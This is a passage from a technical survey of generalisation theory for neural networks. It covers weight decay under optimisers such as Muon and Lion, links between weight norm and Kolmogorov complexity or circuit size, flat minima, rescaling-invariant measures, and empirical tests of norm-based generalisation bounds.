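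**Muon.** Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove that Muon converges to KKT points from any starting weights, with probability 1. Their conditions include a smooth loss, gradient noise of bounded variance, and step sizes below 1/λ whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. With a constant step size, their bound on the distance from the KKT conditions stops falling at a level set by the gradient noise, and larger batches lower that level. The smoothness condition again excludes ReLU networks.

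The constraint may have no effect. A KKT point strictly inside the ball satisfies ∇L̂(θ) = 0, so it can be any stationary point of the unpenalised loss there, whatever its norm. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion stays strictly inside for K steps if ηλ ≤ 1/(2K) and every initial weight is at most 1/(2λ). For 100,000 steps with η = 0.0001, the first condition holds for every λ up to 0.05.

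In practice, weight decay still affects the size of the weights. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that spectral norms drift upwards during training with Muon when there is no decay. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) derives the level at which growth from the updates and shrinkage from the decay balance for AdamW and Muon. If the updates were uncorrelated with one another and had average squared length U², the balance would be

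‖W‖_F² ≈ ηU²/(2λ).

Momentum makes successive updates similar, which raises this value. For Muon on a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, U² is 1,000. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the formula gives a Frobenius norm of about 2.2, far below the 316 the constraint allows. Halving the step size η halves the squared norm given by the formula, but the stationary points of L̂(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² do not depend on η. Inserting λ from an AdamW or Muon run into the ℓ2 penalty therefore gives a theorem about a different set of networks from the set the run can return.

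## Whether a small weight norm is the right measure of simplicity

All three selection rules limit the weight norm, so their guarantees are useful only if networks with small weights can represent the functions that arise in practical problems. Researchers have no general formula for the representation cost of ReLU networks with more than two layers, so they have looked for other links between small weights and simplicity.

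### Weight norm and the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on a fixed universal computer. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, relates it to the weights of looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and gain one position of working memory at each pass. With enough passes, such a network can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step s and has a limited size. Musat proves that

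min ‖θ‖²/s² ~ K(f)/log₂K(f),

where the minimum runs over looped transformers of any size that compute f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The proof translates networks into programs and programs into networks. Let A = ‖θ‖²/s². For the first direction, every non-zero weight has size at least s, so the network has at most A of them. After deleting units without non-zero incoming weights, one can list the remaining weights. Each weight's position takes about log₂A bits, and the values and row counts add a number of bits proportional to A. A fixed simulator can run the network from this list, so K(f) is at most A log₂A plus a multiple of A. Solving for A gives the lower bound on the norm.

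To turn a program of n bits into a network, Musat stores the program in a square grid of weights that are either 0 or s. The position of a non-zero entry carries about log₂n bits, whereas a single value carries at most one, so about n/log₂n non-zero entries are enough. A small circuit with row and column counters reads the grid into the working memory, and a part of fixed size then runs the program. These two parts add a negligible number of weights when n is large.

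The two sides approach each other slowly. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂K is about 50,000, but the grid in the proof has about 375,000 non-zero entries. The theorem also holds for every ℓ_p norm with p ≥ 1 if we replace ‖θ‖²/s² with Σᵢ|θᵢ|ᵖ/sᵖ, because the networks with the smallest norm use weights of size s. In this setting, minimising the norm is almost the same as minimising the number of non-zero weights.

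A short description also limits overfitting, since few networks have one. For a network that halts on every input and fits all n training samples exactly, Musat bounds the error rate on new inputs by

(A log₂A + cA + log(1/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where c is an unspecified constant. If A = 10,000 and n is ten million, the first term is about 1.3%. For networks that do not fit the sample exactly, the bound on the generalisation gap is the square root of the same expression.

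The fixed precision is essential. For a million weights of typical size 0.02 and a step of s = 0.001, A is 400 million and the description in the proof has about 11 billion bits. If no weight exceeds 1 in size, storing each weight directly takes 11 bits, or 11 million bits in total. For this network, counting weights gives a far better bound than the norm does.

Musat also shows that minimising the log loss plus a weight penalty compresses the data almost as well as possible, if λ is right. With the log loss in bits, the required value in the objective L̂(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² is

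λ ≈ 2 log₂C/(s²n),

where C is the length of the best joint description of the model and the data. C is unknown, but a rough guess is enough, because doubling it from a million bits changes λ by only 5%.

This result applies only to global minimisers. No algorithm can find the smallest norm for every target, because it could then be used to compute an unbounded lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can do. Random weights also don't favour short programs the way norm minimisation does. Musat proves that, as networks with independent random weights grow, either almost none of them have a small norm or almost all of them never produce any output.

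### Weight norm and circuit size

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, replaces programs with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which have no loops. He studies functions f for which the number of gates needed to approximate f to within an error e grows like e^(−γ). For γ > 2, these functions form a set that is convex up to a constant factor. To approximate an average of many functions, one can sample some of them at random, using small, coarse circuits for most of the samples and accurate circuits for a few. Together, these circuits need no more gates than a single accurate circuit, up to a constant factor. Jacot cites a measured test error for large language models that falls like n^(−0.095), which corresponds to γ ≈ 18.

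He connects circuits to residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the previous one. The measure of size is roughly

Σᵢ |θᵢ|·‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖,

which multiplies each weight by how strongly the output reacts to it. If this sum is small, one can delete most of the weights at random, rescale the rest and still approximate f, which leaves a small circuit. Conversely, small circuits for a function that is also sufficiently smooth give residual networks with a small value of a closely related measure. The translation loses accuracy. Minimising that measure guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most the square of the optimum, so the guarantee for a function that needs 1,000 gates is a circuit of at most about a million.

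The result does not apply directly to weight decay, because Jacot's measure is a weighted sum of absolute weights. He chose it partly because limiting the ordinary norm of a deep network gives function classes that are far from convex. This non-convexity is also why weight decay can skip parts of the Pareto frontier. He leaves open how to train a network so that it provably reaches a nearly minimal circuit.

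### Flat minima

The main alternative to weight norm as a measure of simplicity is flatness. A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss rises slowly in every direction around it. Gradient descent favours flat minima even without a penalty. With step size η, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh, so the iterates move away if h > 2/η. Training can therefore settle only at minima whose largest curvature is at most 2/η, called stable minima.

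For the network f(x) = a·w·x with x = y = 1, the largest curvature at a minimum with aw = 1 is a² + w². This is the squared norm of the weights, so the flattest minimum also has the smallest norm. With ReLUs and many samples, curvature and norm can differ greatly. Curvature is averaged over the training set, so a unit that is active on few samples can contribute little to it even if its weights are large.

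*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao et al., 2025) shows that, in two-layer networks, flatness limits a weighted version of Σ|a|‖w‖. Each unit's weight in this sum includes the square of the fraction of samples on which the unit is active. This factor alone makes a unit active on 1% of the samples count 10,000 times less than one active on all of them. For inputs spread uniformly over the unit ball in d dimensions, the weight of a unit whose boundary lies at distance t from the centre scales as (1 − t)^(d+2), which is 10⁻¹² at d = 10 and t = 0.9.

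In high dimensions there are many places to put such units. Half the volume of a ten-dimensional unit ball lies within 0.07 of the surface, and the number of separate caps that fit in the ball grows exponentially with d. A network can assign a unit with large weights to each small group of samples and still count as flat. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering" and use such units to prove that the worst generalisation gap among bounded flat solutions can be of order n^(−2/(d+1)). They contrast this with global minimisers of the penalised loss, for which the gap is of order n^(−1/4) or less, up to logarithms.

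| Input dimension d | Data needed to halve the lower bound for flat solutions | Data needed to halve the upper bound for low-norm solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 times | 16 times |
| 50 | 47 million times | 16 times |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ times | 16 times |

The lower bound concerns the worst flat solution, which training may not find, so the simulations matter. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 samples of a linear function of ten inputs, with label noise of variance 1. With learning rate η = 0.9 and no weight decay, the largest curvature hovered around 2/η ≈ 2.2, each unit was active on at most about 10% of the samples, and the mean squared error was about 1.105. With η = 0.01 and weight decay λ = 0.1, all units stayed active and the error was about 0.055.

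The text calls these numbers training errors, and they make sense as distances from the noise-free function at the training inputs. They do not measure error on new inputs. A network that fits all the noise has a distance of about 1, the noise variance. The two runs also differ in step size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. In further runs with 32 to 512 samples at d = 5, the error of the flat solutions fell only like n^(−0.1), while with weight decay it fell faster than n^(−0.5). The linear target favours the penalty, because two ReLU units can express it with small weights.

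*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes other problems with flatness, including experiments in which flatter minima generalised worse. Flatness also depends on how one scales the layers. The minimum a = 10, w = 0.1 computes the same function as a = w = 1 but is fifty times as sharp.

### One function with many norms

The weight norm has the same defect. The selection rules partly avoid it, because min-norm ε-ERM picks the smallest-norm weights among equivalent ones and regularised stationary points have balanced layers. But an ordinary training run may stop long before weight decay has balanced the layers.

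Several measures stay the same under rescaling. The path norm multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends it to networks with biases, skip connections and max pooling. One can also put the weights into a standard form before measuring them. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses an algorithm that rescales a ReLU network so that the absolute weights and bias entering each active hidden unit add up to 1.

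The spectral complexity is the product of the layers' squared spectral norms, multiplied by the sum over layers of each layer's ‖W‖_F² divided by its squared spectral norm. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, note that equalising the layers' spectral norms leaves it unchanged. The table compares these measures for two versions of the same function, f(x) = x, with x = y = 1.

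| Measure | a = w = 1 | a = 10, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weight norm | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest curvature of the loss | 2 | 100.01 |
| Path norm | 1 | 1 |
| Spectral complexity | 2 | 2 |
| Jacot's weighted sum | 2 | 2 |

Normalisation layers create a larger ambiguity, because the function does not depend on the scale of the weights that feed them. Multiplying these weights by c divides their gradient by c, so a step of size c²η on the rescaled weights has the same effect on the function as a step of size η on the original ones. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, prove that a run with fixed step size and weight decay computes the same function at every step as a run with an exponentially growing step size and a different decay schedule. With ηλ = 0.001, for example, gradient descent without decay can match the original run if its step size grows by about 0.2% per step. After 10,000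 steps, its weights are 22,000 times as large as those in the original run.

### Tests on trained networks

Even a rescaling-invariant measure need not track the generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for seven settings: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), step size, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. This gave 2,187 networks, and repeated runs and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They stopped each run when the training loss reached about 0.01, so that differences in fit would not explain differences in the gap.

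They then ranked the networks by each of more than 40 measures and compared each ranking with the ranking by generalisation gap, using Kendall's τ. It is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree on every pair and about 0 for a random ranking. Because one influential setting can dominate τ, they also computed an average τ over comparisons in which only one setting changes.

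| Measure | τ | Average over single changes | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 54% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 69% |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 37% |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 | 23% |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 74% |

The weight norm did little better than chance, and the spectral bound tended to rank networks in the wrong order. The path norm looks better, but a measure based only on the network's depth would reach a τ of 0.362. That measure's average over single changes would be only 0.11, so the path norm does capture more than depth. Much of the poor ranking came from dropout, which usually reduces the generalisation gap, whereas the weight norm was larger in networks trained with more dropout.

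Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averages hide failures. They compared pairs of networks that differ in one setting and recorded how often each of 24 measures predicted the wrong direction of change. In about 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, every measure was always wrong for at least one setting change. Norm-based measures did best when only the step size changed. Some Frobenius-norm bounds rose with the number of samples, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.

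They illustrate the difficulty with a maximum-margin linear classifier, whose error rate can be bounded by a multiple of its weight norm. Multiplying the weights by 10 after training multiplies the bound by 10 but changes no prediction. In their view, the norm is an effect of the data and the training rule, so it need not predict what happens when one changes something else.

These tests do not refute the upper bounds for the three rules, which compare the returned network with a small network that expresses the target. The trained networks may have had much larger norms than necessary. But if a trained network's norm barely correlates with its generalisation gap, a bound on that norm does not explain why one training setting works better than another.

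Later tests have given mixed results. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a deep image network, on FashionMNIST clothing images. With SGD and a step size of 0.01, the path norm was about 10⁵ for the smallest samples and fell steadily as the sample grew. With Adam and the same step size, it was near 0.1 and did not change steadily. Reducing Adam's step size to 0.001 raised it to between 10⁵ and 10⁶ for small samples. The test error barely differed. After the network had classified every training example correctly, the path norm drifted down under SGD and up under Adam.

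*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) supports the norm as a measure of simplicity in a narrower setting. In five networks of width 512 with different activations and regularisation, the root-mean-square weight when test performance improved was 0.0219 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. The activation function affected how soon a network reached this level but had little effect on the level itself. This agrees with the theory that the norm falls slowly after the network fits the training data, but five networks of one width are not enough to show that the threshold holds generally.

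### Numerical bounds for practical networks

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally either vacuous, meaning that they guarantee no more than a trivial prediction does, or impossible to compute. The spectral bound that Yi and colleagues start from is an example. For a network with five layers of width 1,000, each with spectral norm 2 and squared Frobenius norm 400, inputs of length 1 and a margin of 10, the bound needs about a billion samples to fall below 1, even if its unspecified constant is 1.

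Ledent and colleagues tested their low-rank bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bounds grew more slowly with width than earlier ones, while the actual generalisation gap stayed roughly constant. To encourage low rank in the fully connected networks, they placed four linear layers before each non-linear hidden layer, which is not normal practice.

Some bounds that combine norm and flatness give informative values. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network with random noise added to its weights, and compare its distribution with one fixed before seeing the data. If the noise has standard deviation s and the fixed distribution is the same noise around zero, the complexity term is ‖θ‖²/(2s²), a multiple of the ratio A in Musat's theorem. The noise that the network tolerates corresponds to the fixed precision in that theorem. For a million weights of typical size 0.02 and 50,000 samples, the standard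 bound falls below 1 only if s exceeds about 0.18, nine times the typical weight. Most networks would not tolerate that much noise. Dziugaite and Roy obtained informative values in 2017 by optimising the bound over a large set of noise distributions.

Zhang and Louis find that one common PAC-Bayes measure is nearly the same for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differ clearly. A better measure is the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. It gives a bound that is close to the test error and orders the three datasets correctly. Because this measure does not use the trained weights or the training procedure, it cannot show how weight decay or the choice of optimiser affects generalisation.
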